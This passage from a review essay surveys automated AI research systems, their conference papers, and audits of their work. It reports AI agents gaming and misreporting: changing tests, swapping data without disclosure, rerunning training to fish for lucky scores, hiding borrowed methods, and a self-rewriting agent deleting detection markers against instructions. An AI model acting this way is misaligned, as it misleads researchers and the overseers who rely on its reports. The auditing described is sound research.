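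The successful paper reported a negative result from training small neural networks on arithmetic expressions. A penalty meant to improve how the networks handled unfamiliar combinations didn't help. The team examined the code and found that about 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data. The test therefore partly measured memory, which weakens any conclusion about unfamiliar combinations.

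The paper's description of the method was also misleading. It suggested that the penalty acted on the network's hidden state (its running summary of what it has read so far), but the code applied it to the inputs. One of the two published reviews repeats this mistake in its summary and recommends acceptance. Neither review mentions the overlap in the data, which a reader could hardly have discovered without running the code.

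### Conferences that invited machine-written papers

Larger trials give acceptance rates for many papers, but their judging is less independent. Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, required every paper to have an AI system as its main author. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers received 253 complete submissions and accepted 48, or 19%. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 scored every paper from 1 to 6. Only the 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went on to a human expert, so the trial can't show how many good papers the models rejected.

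The three models rated the papers quite differently, with average scores of 2.30 from GPT-5, 3.0 from Claude and 4.23 from Gemini. On the papers that people also reviewed, GPT-5's scores differed from the human scores by 0.91 points on average and Gemini's by 2.73, more than half the length of the scale. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that the paper reported only the results that worked.

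Authors also had to state how much of the work AI had done. They credited it with at least 95% of every stage, from hypothesis to manuscript, in 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers. These figures imply an acceptance rate of about 12% for the most automated papers and 21% for the rest. The difference doesn't prove that human help improved the papers, because better researchers may have chosen to be more involved. *The Denario project* (2025), which describes a system that wrote one of the accepted papers, counts five fully AI-generated papers among those accepted, while the organisers' percentage implies about seven.

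The organisers also ran a program that looked up every reference on the web and flagged at least one as possibly invented in about 56% of submissions. The existence of a cited paper is one of the few things in a manuscript that a program can check easily, so this high rate is a bad sign for claims that are harder to check.

The other trial with published figures is the International Conference on AI Scientists, ICAIS 2025. *AiraXiv* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conference accepted 26 of 82 AI-generated papers (31.7%) and 16 of 32 human-written ones (50%). Three AI reviewers assessed each paper and a human expert made the final decision. With so few papers, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The AI scores predicted the experts' decisions fairly well, but if the experts saw the scores before deciding, some of that agreement came from the scores'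 influence on them.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* used SAR, a lenient reviewer, to review 39 papers from each of three coding agents. SAR recommended accepting 41% of Claude Code's papers, 13% of Codex's and 5% of Kimi Code's. It would have accepted 52% of the human papers that ICLR rejected, so by its standards the machine-written papers were weaker on average.

The company Intology reported a more prestigious acceptance, for a paper from its research system Zochi at ACL 2025, a major conference on language technology. Kirgis and colleagues point out that people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

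### Checks at every stage

The Agentic Scientist, which Sakana AI released in October 2026, tries to catch errors before a paper reaches any reviewer. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores attempts to improve it, or has an agent draft both. Several workers then search for improvements in parallel, and each worker repeats the same cycle:

1. An ideation agent reads the results so far, without running anything, and writes down a hypothesis that could turn out false, a plan, and a rubric, which is a list of criteria that the experiment must meet.
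2. An execution agent writes the code, runs it and collects evidence on each criterion.
3. If every criterion is met, the system marks the idea as complete.
4. If the new program works and has a higher score than the worker's previous best, it becomes the new best, whether or not it met the rubric.

After the search, other agents run ablations on the winning program and write the paper. The writing agent must link each claim to the file that supports it. Ordinary code checks that the links are there, and an audit agent looks for conclusions that go beyond the evidence.

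Fixing the criteria before the experiment makes it harder for an agent to redefine success afterwards, but a rubric covers only what its writers thought to include. In one task described by Lange and colleagues, the system had to improve how a small model was trained to solve mathematics problems. In two of three runs with the model Kimi K3, the agent also changed the test. The original test allowed one answer per problem, but the agent let the small model answer several times and take a majority vote. This raised the score without improving the training. No criterion required the test to stay the same, so neither the rubric nor the scoring program flagged the change, and the researchers found it only by inspecting the code.

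On the same task, a fixed test gave good evidence of a real improvement. In runs with Claude Opus 4.7, the best programs scored up to 68.0% on problems that the system had never had access to, compared with 47.8% for the starting program. These scores aren't evidence of a new idea, and Lange and colleagues say that the gains came from combining techniques that other people had published.

They also varied parts of the system, running each version three times. Two workers made faster progress than one, but four gave no further benefit. Letting the workers read each other's conclusions sped up the search, though the difference in final scores was not statistically significant. In a separate comparison across five tasks, the choice of language model affected the papers' review scores more than the choice of software that ran it. All of these comparisons kept the rubrics on, so they don't measure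 how much the rubrics contributed.

### From generated draft to accepted paper

A development version of The Agentic Scientist also helped produce a paper on error diffusion, a way of training neural networks without backpropagation, the standard method. ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, accepted the paper as a talk. People chose the subject, the benchmarks and the first rubrics, one of which banned code that used disguised backpropagation. The system worked out how to extend error diffusion from two categories to many, and reached 96.7% accuracy on handwritten digits and 61.7% on a standard set of small photographs.

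The researchers then checked the code, the figures and every reference. Before submission, they added text equal to 17.5% of the draft's length and deleted 10.7% of the draft. They changed a claim that the new method "significantly exceeds" the standard one on some control tasks to say the two performed on a par. They also removed several citations that didn't support the claims attached to them.

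The three reviewers recommended a strong accept, a weak accept and a weak reject. Their comments led to a clearer account of the method and a more careful choice of terms. But the reviewers read the corrected version, so nobody knows whether they would have noticed the exaggerated claim. The failure rate is also unknown, because Lange and colleagues submitted only this paper. The paper's acceptance shows that researchers can use the system to help write a publishable paper if they check its work.

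Peer reviewers are well placed to judge whether a paper is clear, relevant and worth reading, which no automatic test can settle, but they mostly have to take the experiments on trust. That trust has some basis with human authors, who usually know what they ran and have a reputation to lose. There is less reason to trust The AI Scientist. One of its papers named the wrong graphics cards for its experiments, because the model had no access to that information and stated it anyway.

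Reviewers could verify more of a paper if they also received its code and logs. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* reports that such records raised accuracy from 53.7% to 81.5% in the updated version of Luo and colleagues' audit. Few human reviewers have time to read thousands of lines of code for each submission. The Agentic Scientist's papers link claims to files, which could make checking quicker, and its developers want to build an interface that takes a reader from any claim to the experiment behind it.

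## Audits and replications of automated research

Some researchers have audited automated research by reading the code and logs behind the results, or by giving a system a question that people had already answered and comparing the two answers. Such audits began long before language models.

### AM and its rules of interest

In the 1970s, Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics without any theorem to prove or problem to solve. *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (1977) describes how AM started with about a hundred incomplete concepts from set theory, such as the union of two sets, and 250 hand-written rules, called heuristics. These rules proposed small tasks and gave reasons for doing them. For example, a rule might propose generalising prime numbers because primes had turned out to be useful. AM worked through the tasks in order of priority, and further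 rules rated its discoveries for usefulness and interestingness.

In one hour, AM rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts, including the natural numbers and arithmetic. It also arrived at unique factorisation, the theorem that every whole number above one is a product of primes in exactly one way. AM could not prove theorems, so its only support for this one was that it fitted the program's examples.

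Much of the rest was worthless. For example, AM defined an operation that checks whether two things are equal and puts the answer, true or false, into a set. One of its few new finds was correct but only a curiosity. It stated that any angle up to 180 degrees is within one degree of the sum of two angles that each measure a prime number of degrees (AM counted 0 and 1 as primes). This is true because even numbers of that size are sums of two primes.

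Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complained that the techniques behind Lenat's program AM were obscure, despite its impressive performance. They listed points on which Lenat's description was unclear and used AM to illustrate a wider problem in AI, where researchers built large programs without clearly stating the theory behind them, which left others little to build on. Lenat wished they had dissected somebody else's program, but he admitted to some sloppiness and agreed with their call for better reporting.

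Anyone could check AM's mathematics, and the audit didn't show that it was wrong. It was harder to tell how much of AM's success came from its rules for judging what was interesting, and how much came from a programmer who already knew how elementary mathematics develops.

Lenat also asked why AM eventually stopped making discoveries. He first thought the cause was that it couldn't invent new rules for the new fields it reached, so it had to explore number theory with rules written for sets. He then built Eurisko, which could explore rules as well as concepts. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown put more weight on how AM stored its concepts, as short programs in the language Lisp. Lisp is so close to mathematics that a small edit to one of these programs often produces another meaningful concept. For example, a program that tests whether two lists are identical compares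 their first items and then the rest. Without the comparison of items, it tests only whether the lists are the same length, which is a step towards the idea of number.

If Lenat and Brown were right, AM's rules of interest were choosing among candidates that were already unusually good. This would also help explain why AM stopped finding good concepts, since a careless edit is more likely to ruin a long definition. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, judged that AM hadn't fulfilled its promise, but noted that Lenat was unusual in going back to find out why. Most AI projects became briefly famous for a few examples, and then people left them alone.

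### The audits of 2025

*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, February 2025) reports an independent test of the AI Scientist, which became well known in 2024. The test used the version that modifies supplied code, running on GPT-4o. Beel and colleagues gave it a small recommender system that predicts how people will rate films, with the goal of reducing the recommender's energy use. They supplied two ideas, and the AI Scientist added ten.

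Five of the 12 experiments never ran, because the system couldn't fix its coding errors. With so few attempts, the underlying failure rate could plausibly be from a fifth to two thirds.

The novelty check did worse. The system labelled all 12 ideas as new, including two of their own that Beel and colleagues knew were not. One of the other ten was micro-batching, a well-established way of training a model on a few examples at a time. The system also rated each idea for interestingness, but these ratings had no apparent effect on what it did next.

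Four of the seven finished papers contained wrong or invented numbers. One paper was about e-fold cross-validation, an energy-saving version of a standard way of testing a model. The experiment was supposed to try four settings but used the same one throughout, and it never re-ran the standard method for comparison. The paper still presented the energy-saving version as superior. Beel and colleagues say this is impossible by design, because the method can only save energy. Another paper claimed an energy saving because training took 115 seconds instead of 116, although memory use had gone up.

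The system's built-in reviewer rejected all seven papers but missed all the serious errors. It also rejected nine of ten human-written papers from a set in which human reviewers had accepted half, so its rejections were weak evidence of poor quality.

This audit covered one dataset and one research topic, and a third-year undergraduate did the technical work. But the errors are in the published code and papers, so others can check them. Each paper took about $6 and three and a half hours of human effort to produce, which is probably less time than a careful reader would need to find all its errors.

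Other systems also had trouble with novelty. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts on language technology to look for copying in 50 machine-written research documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 36 of them, all proposals, for the test, using the program from Si and colleagues' study of research ideas. The other 14 were examples that developers had published to showcase their systems: ten papers from The AI Scientist and four proposals from Si and colleagues.

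The experts gave a document 5 out of 5 if its method matched one or two earlier papers step for step, and 4 if it took a large part of its method from two or three papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the earlier papers' authors whether they agreed. The authors confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. The figure is 36% if it includes cases in which the authors could not be reached. The experts considered only two documents completely original.

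Copying was confirmed in five of the 14 showcased examples, compared with seven of the 36 fresh proposals. One of Si and colleagues' examples proposed measuring a model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph". A 2023 paper had already described the same technique, calling the graph a weighted adjacency matrix. The experts who rated this proposal in the original study had not noticed the overlap.

The study's main weakness is that it had no human-written proposals for comparison. People borrow methods too, so the 24% doesn't measure how much worse the machines are. Gupta and Pruthi also told the experts to presume plagiarism, which may have made them too ready to find it. The source authors partly guarded against this, lowering the score by at least two points in four cases. But researchers may also be quick to recognise their own work in somebody else's.

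Luo and colleagues examined how such systems select what to report. In September 2025, they tested a later version of The AI Scientist and another open-source system, Agent Laboratory, on a puzzle they had invented, so neither system could have been trained on it. In the puzzle, a hidden rule accepts or rejects strings of coloured shapes.

The systems first had to choose four of 20 datasets on which to test their methods. When Agent Laboratory made a choice, it took the first four on the list 82% of the time, regardless of how the list was ordered. The AI Scientist chose fairly evenly among five levels of difficulty, but when the researchers told it the best known score on each dataset, the share of its choices from the easiest level rose from 18% to 47%. Favoring easy datasets is poor practice, but it would be an odd way to cheat, because high existing scores are harder to improve on.

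To test whether The AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory looked at the test answers, Luo and colleagues made 20% or 30% of those answers wrong. A system that had learned the rule perfectly would score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would be suspicious. Neither system had looked at the answers. But in five of 20 runs, The AI Scientist swapped the supplied data for a smaller sample or for data it had generated itself. Three of these runs reported scores of 100%, and the papers didn't always disclose the swap. Agent Laboratory also swapped the data in two of 20 runs and disclosed neither swap.

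The last test concerned selective reporting. Both systems run several experiments and then pick one to develop or report. Machine learning researchers are supposed to make this choice using validation data and leave the test data alone until the end, because otherwise the winner's test score is partly luck. Luo and colleagues took sets of five finished experiments, ranked from best to worst, and reversed only their test scores, so that the worst experiment had the best test score. In 200 trials, The AI Scientist picked the worst experiment 49% of the time after the change and never before it. Agent Laboratory picked it 10% of the time after the change and 1% of the time before.

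### Attempts at open research questions in 2026

The audits of 2025 mostly found faults in work that systems had chosen for themselves. In 2026, researchers began to set harder tasks and to report failed attempts as well as successes. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts in which six language-model agents tried to take a machine-learning project from idea to paper. Three broke down during implementation or evaluation. Agents4Science, a conference that required AI authors, accepted the fourth, so someone who read only the accepted papers would not have known about the three failures. Recurring faults included drifting from the planned method when it proved difficult and declaring success despite obvious failure.

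In July, Kirgis and colleagues reported a test in which Claude Opus 4.8 worked on two research questions from unpublished papers. The first was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The second was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble the data it expects. For each question, Claude had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and rented graphics processors. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded Claude's papers on a six-point scale. They gave the first a 2 and the second a 1, both clear rejections.

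The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and reviewed the literature well enough to impress the graders. Their first hypotheses resembled those the human authors had started with, but the agents abandoned these ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. On the second question, the agent gave up six approaches in the first 14 hours, with 110 hours remaining, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this "a huge leap".

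Each agent could send drafts to a model judge that saw only the finished paper. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the judge never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that human graders made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over with a new approach. So a judge's criticism can be correct without leading agents to change their approach. Kirgis and colleagues say they can't tell how good this judge was, because it saw only bad papers and might have rejected good ones too.

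Some of the study's leaders disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. Before the experiment, they surveyed 12 of their co-authors, whose median estimate was a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance. The set-up may also have encouraged one of the failures, since it required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that they had made no progress.

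In October, Owen and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress, published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which describes a test with a numerical target. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 for a new way to improve a language model after its initial training. They compared the results with SDPO, a recently published technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

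On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it slowed training considerably, and adjusting for this lowers the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models reported more than this. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores. Fable 5 noted that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This works because scores vary by chance. If their standard deviation is one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the change being tested is useless. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the existing work behind them.

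### Why a measurable score did not prevent exaggeration

Most of these tasks had a checkable objective, and systems overstated their results anyway.

| Task | Checkable objective | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| Saving energy in a recommender (Beel and colleagues) | Yes: accuracy, time and memory | Yes, including invented numbers |
| Hidden-rule puzzle (Luo and colleagues) | Yes: accuracy, with a known ceiling | Yes, in some runs |
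| Two unpublished questions (Kirgis and colleagues) | No | No invented results, but one sweeping conclusion |
| New training method (Owen and Bye) | Yes: test scores and training time | Yes, by both models |

The systems were able to exaggerate despite the scores because they decided which runs to count, which data to use and how to describe the outcome. But the scores let the auditors prove that they had. Luo and colleagues could tell that 100% was too high because they had set the ceiling, and Owen and Bye could remove the lucky repeats and recalculate. On the two unpublished questions, the graders could only argue that the evidence was insufficient.

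GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both of the later studies, because Kirgis and colleagues repeated their second question with it. In that repeat, it registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding without inventing a positive one. The comparison proves little, because the tasks and instructions differed and these are single projects. But models are trained partly by being rewarded for high scores, so it would not be surprising if they exaggerated most when there was a score to raise.

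The CIFAR speedrun is a contest to train a neural network to 94% accuracy on a standard set of small photographs as fast as possible on one graphics processor. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* tested three models on this task and reports that Fable 5 got the best result and also satisfied the letter of the task while evading its purpose.

### Four kinds of failure

Results in these studies failed in four ways: they were false, not new, or true but trivial, or the paper misreported how the system got them. A judge of interestingness can handle some of these failures much better than others.

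Such a judge is meant to filter out trivial results. Discarding AM's operation for putting "true" into a set, or a saving of one second in 116, would take little taste. The model judges in earlier experiments could also recognise many minor variations. The risk is that they discard useful work too. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI system that sped up a piece of code used in AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, improving on the best human version by more than 15%. The engineers who had set the task said the strategy was like that of the best human programmers, "but executed better". A judge looking for new ideas might well reject this work, although it would benefit everyone who runs the code.

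To catch unoriginal work, a judge has to find the original. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals, then tested several detectors on them. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o was given both the proposal and its source, the models recognised the copy about 89% of the time. When they had to search a database of papers for the source, as research systems do, the rates fell to 51% and 69%. Turnitin, a commercial service, caught none of the 36 proposals it checked. The test included no original proposals, so it doesn't show how often the detectors would wrongly flag original work.

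The novelty filter in Si and colleagues' program removed only about 1% of proposals. Human experts can also miss copies when their task is to rate how new an idea seems, as they did with the resonance graph, and a judge of interestingness has the same task. A separate search for the closest earlier work is more likely to catch copies, especially if the person searching has a reason to be suspicious.

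False results are even harder to detect, because an error can make a result more interesting. For example, a way of testing models that used fewer resources and also worked better would be remarkable. A well-informed judge might know that this was impossible, as Beel and colleagues did, but few errors so directly contradict something already known. Finding the rest usually requires reading the code or rerunning the experiment.

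A judge that reads only the paper can barely tell misreported work from sound work. When Luo and colleagues gave their auditing model only the paper, it detected 32% of cases of selective reporting and wrongly flagged 25% of sound projects. With the logs and code, it detected 67% and wrongly flagged 27%. Misreporting can also raise a paper's interestingness rating, since a large improvement from a new method sounds more interesting than a lucky run of an old one.

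### Whether stronger models make fewer errors

Developers reply that these are faults of early systems and that stronger models will reduce them. Sakana AI bases this forecast partly on the rising review scores of its papers. Some auditors agree with it. Beel and colleagues describe the failings they found as technical hurdles that they expect later systems to overcome.

There is good evidence that automated research systems have improved at engineering. In early 2025, a system running on GPT-4o failed to complete five of 12 small experiments. In 2026, the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues worked for six days and overcame every technical obstacle except one bug in the software that ran them. They also had far more time and money, so the change in model can't explain all of the improvement. But in trial runs without extended reasoning, the same model skimmed the literature and wrote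 papers the researchers found impossible to follow, which suggests that better reasoning helps with more than code.

Broader measurements also suggest that AI is getting better at research work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, scored models on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as planning a research project. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. AI had failed every task in an earlier trial by one of their colleagues, though that trial used fewer tasks and may have had stricter marking. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that models are improving fast at skills that matter for AI research and that these skills are becoming harder to measure.

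*AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that a human researcher independently pursued and published one of The AI Scientist's more creative proposals after the system's release. This counts in the system's favour, since the researcher evidently thought the idea was worth the effort. But the system had written hundreds of papers in a week, so one match is weak evidence about the rest.

Honest reporting shows much less sign of improvement. Fable 5 and Sol were far more capable than the models audited in 2025, and they still inflated their scores. Owen and Bye also tried two newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of all, with a method it derived from a partial copy of SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in its account, although it had searched the supplied code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and abandoned it after several bad results. The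 change it presented as its main novelty contributed little to its score.

Undisclosed borrowing could get worse as models improve, because a model trained on more text has more to borrow from and can adapt it more skilfully. A better model should also be better at finding an idea's source, but this only helps if someone asks it to search.

Some of the faults don't depend much on the model. The systems that Luo and colleagues tested chose experiments by test score because the designers had given the selection step access to the scores. Removing that access would fix most of the problem, even with an old model. Most of the problem with repeated runs would also go away, even with an old model, if the person who set the task fixed the number of runs in advance and carried out the final measurement.

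Judgement about research may be improving, but the evidence is thin. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reported in November on a benchmark that gives agents 12 hours and powerful processors for each of 25 machine-learning problems. The agents must design their own experiments and measures of success. All five models tested fell below the target, but a single round of results can't show a trend. Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier would have, and they plan to repeat their test. Each repeat will need a new paper, because the latest models have usually been trained on the old one, but some papers' results are easier to match than others.

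## What happens when results are checked by proof, program or laboratory

The systems in those audits reported on their own work. Other projects search just as broadly, but use a computer, a proof checker or a laboratory to check whether a result holds.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, searches for computer programs. The user describes the problem in words and supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, which here means code that runs a candidate and returns a score. The system then repeats four steps:

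1. It picks some of the better programs from its archive and puts them into a prompt.
2. Language models propose changes to the code.
3. The evaluator runs each changed program and scores it.
4. Programs that work and rank highly enter the archive and can become parents.

The archive also has to stay varied, or everything in it would soon descend from one early success. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two ways to maintain variety, which are MAP-Elites, with features such as a program's length and complexity, and splitting the population into islands that evolve mostly separately. A long, complex program can then survive alongside a short, simple one, but both still have to run and receive a score.

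The best-known result is AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications, which works for complex numbers. The school method takes 64, and a method from 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve also raised the record for how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping in 11 dimensions, from 592 to 593. Anyone can check both results without knowing how the system found them. The multiplication method is an algebraic identity, so checking it means comparing 4,096 coefficients with their correct values. Checking the sphere arrangement means calculating the 175,528 distances between pairs of spheres, which takes a computer a moment.

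DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey, also lists practical uses, including circuit design and the scheduling of work in data centres. DeepMind reports that the scheduling rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. Outsiders can recheck the sphere result themselves, but this figure relies on the company's own measurements.

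Outsiders can also compete on such problems, and their results can be compared without a panel of judges. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system of the same type that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

### Writing the evaluator

Most of the difficulty shifts to designing the evaluator. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that mathematicians used AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known answer to most of them and improved on several, but it was also very good at finding loopholes in the evaluators. Terence Tao, one of the mathematicians, gives the example of a search for a polygon in which every corner is equally far from four other corners. The first evaluator accepted distances that were equal up to a tiny numerical error, so AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same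 place. Someone has to notice a loophole like this before they can close it with exact arithmetic.

People who use AlphaEvolve often don't know at the start exactly what to ask for. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts working with the system, reports that they spent many months discovering hidden constraints and finding a scoring method that led to valid solutions. They learned what they wanted partly by seeing what the search returned. For example, a mathematician who gets back a polygon with its corners piled up changes the evaluator and starts again. The objective was therefore checkable in every round, but it wasn't fixed from the beginning.

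It is less clear how much AlphaEvolve's varied archive contributes to its results. DeepMind compared the full system with one that kept altering the same starting program, and the full system did better on both tasks tested. This shows that building on earlier programs helps, but it doesn't separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of starting from better programs.

### An archive of agents that rewrite themselves

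*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) comes closer to testing the archive itself. A Gödel machine is a theoretical AI that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove the change is an improvement. Such proofs are infeasible for real software, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) replaces them with coding tests.

The search starts with one coding agent, a language model with software that lets it read and edit files. In each round, the program picks an agent from the archive and has it modify its own software, leaving the language model unchanged. The new agent then attempts a set of coding tasks, such as fixing real bugs from SWE-bench, where each project's tests check whether the fix works.

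A new agent joins the archive if it still runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. This is a minimal criterion, like POET's. When choosing parents, the program favours agents that solve more tasks and agents that have had few offspring. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

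The comparison version had no archive and always modified the latest agent that could still edit code. It did significantly worse on the same tests. One bad modification could handicap every later agent, while the full system could return to an earlier agent and branch from there. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent also scored below their parents. A rule that kept only improvements would have discarded both, along with whatever they contributed to the final agent.

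The control was a weak baseline. It had to continue from its latest version even when the previous one was better, whereas ordinary hill climbing returns to the best version so far. The comparison is therefore good evidence that being able to return to earlier versions helps, but weaker evidence that keeping a wide range of inferior agents does. The control and the full system were also scored on the same coding tasks, so the experiment can't show what an archive would achieve without an objective.

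The Huxley–Gödel Machine, a successor described in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), is designed to recognise stepping stones better. Its search is guided by a score for a whole clade, meaning an agent together with its descendants, so a mediocre agent with excellent descendants can outrank a good one with poor descendants. However, the program has to spend compute on some descendants before it has any evidence about their ancestor's value. Gangloff similarly found that the best guide to a mathematical definition's importance was its later use.

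These tests are also slower than checking spheres. A single DGM run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000 in model use.

In a separate experiment, the DGM also exploited a loophole in its scoring. The researchers wanted an agent that would stop falsely reporting that it had used its tools, and the scoring program relied on special markers in the agent's logs to detect this fault. One agent removed the markers, despite instructions not to tamper with them. It got a perfect score because the program could no longer detect the fault, although the fault remained. The researchers discovered this by reading the agent's code.

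### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

It is much harder to get a false result past a proof checker. Mathematicians suddenly needed proof checkers on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to the internal model that had produced the company's Navier–Stokes proof the month before. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. About 9% of the problems therefore led to a manuscript. On average, each result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

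None of this was open-ended search, because every attempt had a fixed goal that the model hadn't chosen. The variety came from the list of problems. The results are some evidence against the view that pursuing an ambitious goal directly usually prevents you from reaching it, since a model that worked directly on thousands of open problems solved hundreds of them.

Lehman and Stanley could reply that mathematicians have spent decades producing partial results on many old problems, so the stepping stones may already have existed. For example, one of the manuscripts proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which mathematicians had been working on since 1960. This reply is plausible, but it narrows the original claim to goals that have no such earlier work behind them.

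About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, the proof checker whose library Gangloff studied. Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a model can submit any number of proofs without filling the results with flukes. Testing hundreds of hypotheses on one dataset, as AutoDiscovery does, can carry that risk.

The papers without Lean code had no such protection, and OpenAI had warned that some of their results could have problems. It withdrew three of them a day after release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error ruined an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Three withdrawals among roughly 400 unchecked papers is a low number, but errors of this kind can go unnoticed for years.

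### What a checked proof leaves open

Lean checks that a statement follows from its definitions, but somebody still has to make sure that it is the right statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean for mathematics, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem written as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

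That mistake is harmless because it makes the proof impossible. A mistake that made a hard theorem easy would be worse, because Lean would accept a proof of the wrong statement.

The Lean code can also cover less than a paper's title suggests. Xena counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them (13%), the code doesn't state the main theorem. For example, the code for the paper on Lech's conjecture covers Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that every file contained the main result, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" might assume so.

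For most theorems, an expert can quickly compare the statement in the code with the one in the paper, but some take far more work. The company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof runs to thousands of pages. Reading the statement alone requires understanding about 5,600 lines of definitions. Compiling a proof can also take a lot of memory. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Xena's author ran out of memory trying to compile it at home. He succeeded on a machine Anthropic lent him, which had 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

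These are extreme cases, and the usual cost has fallen quickly. Taylor (2026), *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own papers. Finding proofs has also become cheap. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of solving its ten problems at roughly $2,000, and each solution came with a Lean proof.

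To find important theorems to prove, OpenAI relied on mathematicians' judgment of what was interesting by choosing problems they had left open. It describes the ten problems as being of substantial interest to their mathematical communities, and that interest long predates the model. Lean would also have certified 722 dull variations on known lemmas, because it checks only whether a proof is correct.

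Mathematicians have complained mostly about things other than whether the results are true. An independent advisory group hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study asked AI companies to stop testing hard problems on private models and to publish the prompts, computing time and cost behind each result. Constantin quotes the group's worry about "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". The group's members called OpenAI's release a beginning, since people still have to read the proofs and work out what else they lead to.

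### Ten measured failures in language models

Experiments on AI systems rarely allow a proof, but their results can be measured. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic had AI agents work as alignment researchers on ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten failures, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

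This result is compatible with *TASTE*, in which the best model barely did better than chance at picking the safety proposals that experts preferred. An agent that can run an experiment and measure the failure rate doesn't need to guess well beforehand. It can try a method that sounds unpromising and drop it an hour later if the failure rate doesn't fall. Most human researchers have to be choosier, because each attempt takes them longer.

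A measured failure rate guarantees less than a proof does. For example, a test for sycophancy might count how often a model abandons a correct answer after a user objects. A training method could lower that count by making the model stubborn, so that it also sticks to its wrong answers. Adding cases in which the user is right would expose this, but whoever designs the test has to think of including them. The phrase "well-characterized" in the paper's title is important because people had already decided what each failure was and how to count it. An agent would have no such count to reduce for a failure that nobody has described yet.

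Luck also affects the result when the best of many measured methods is chosen, as it did when Fable 5 repeated its training runs. The chosen method therefore needs to be measured again on new examples.

### An unknown enzyme system in viral DNA

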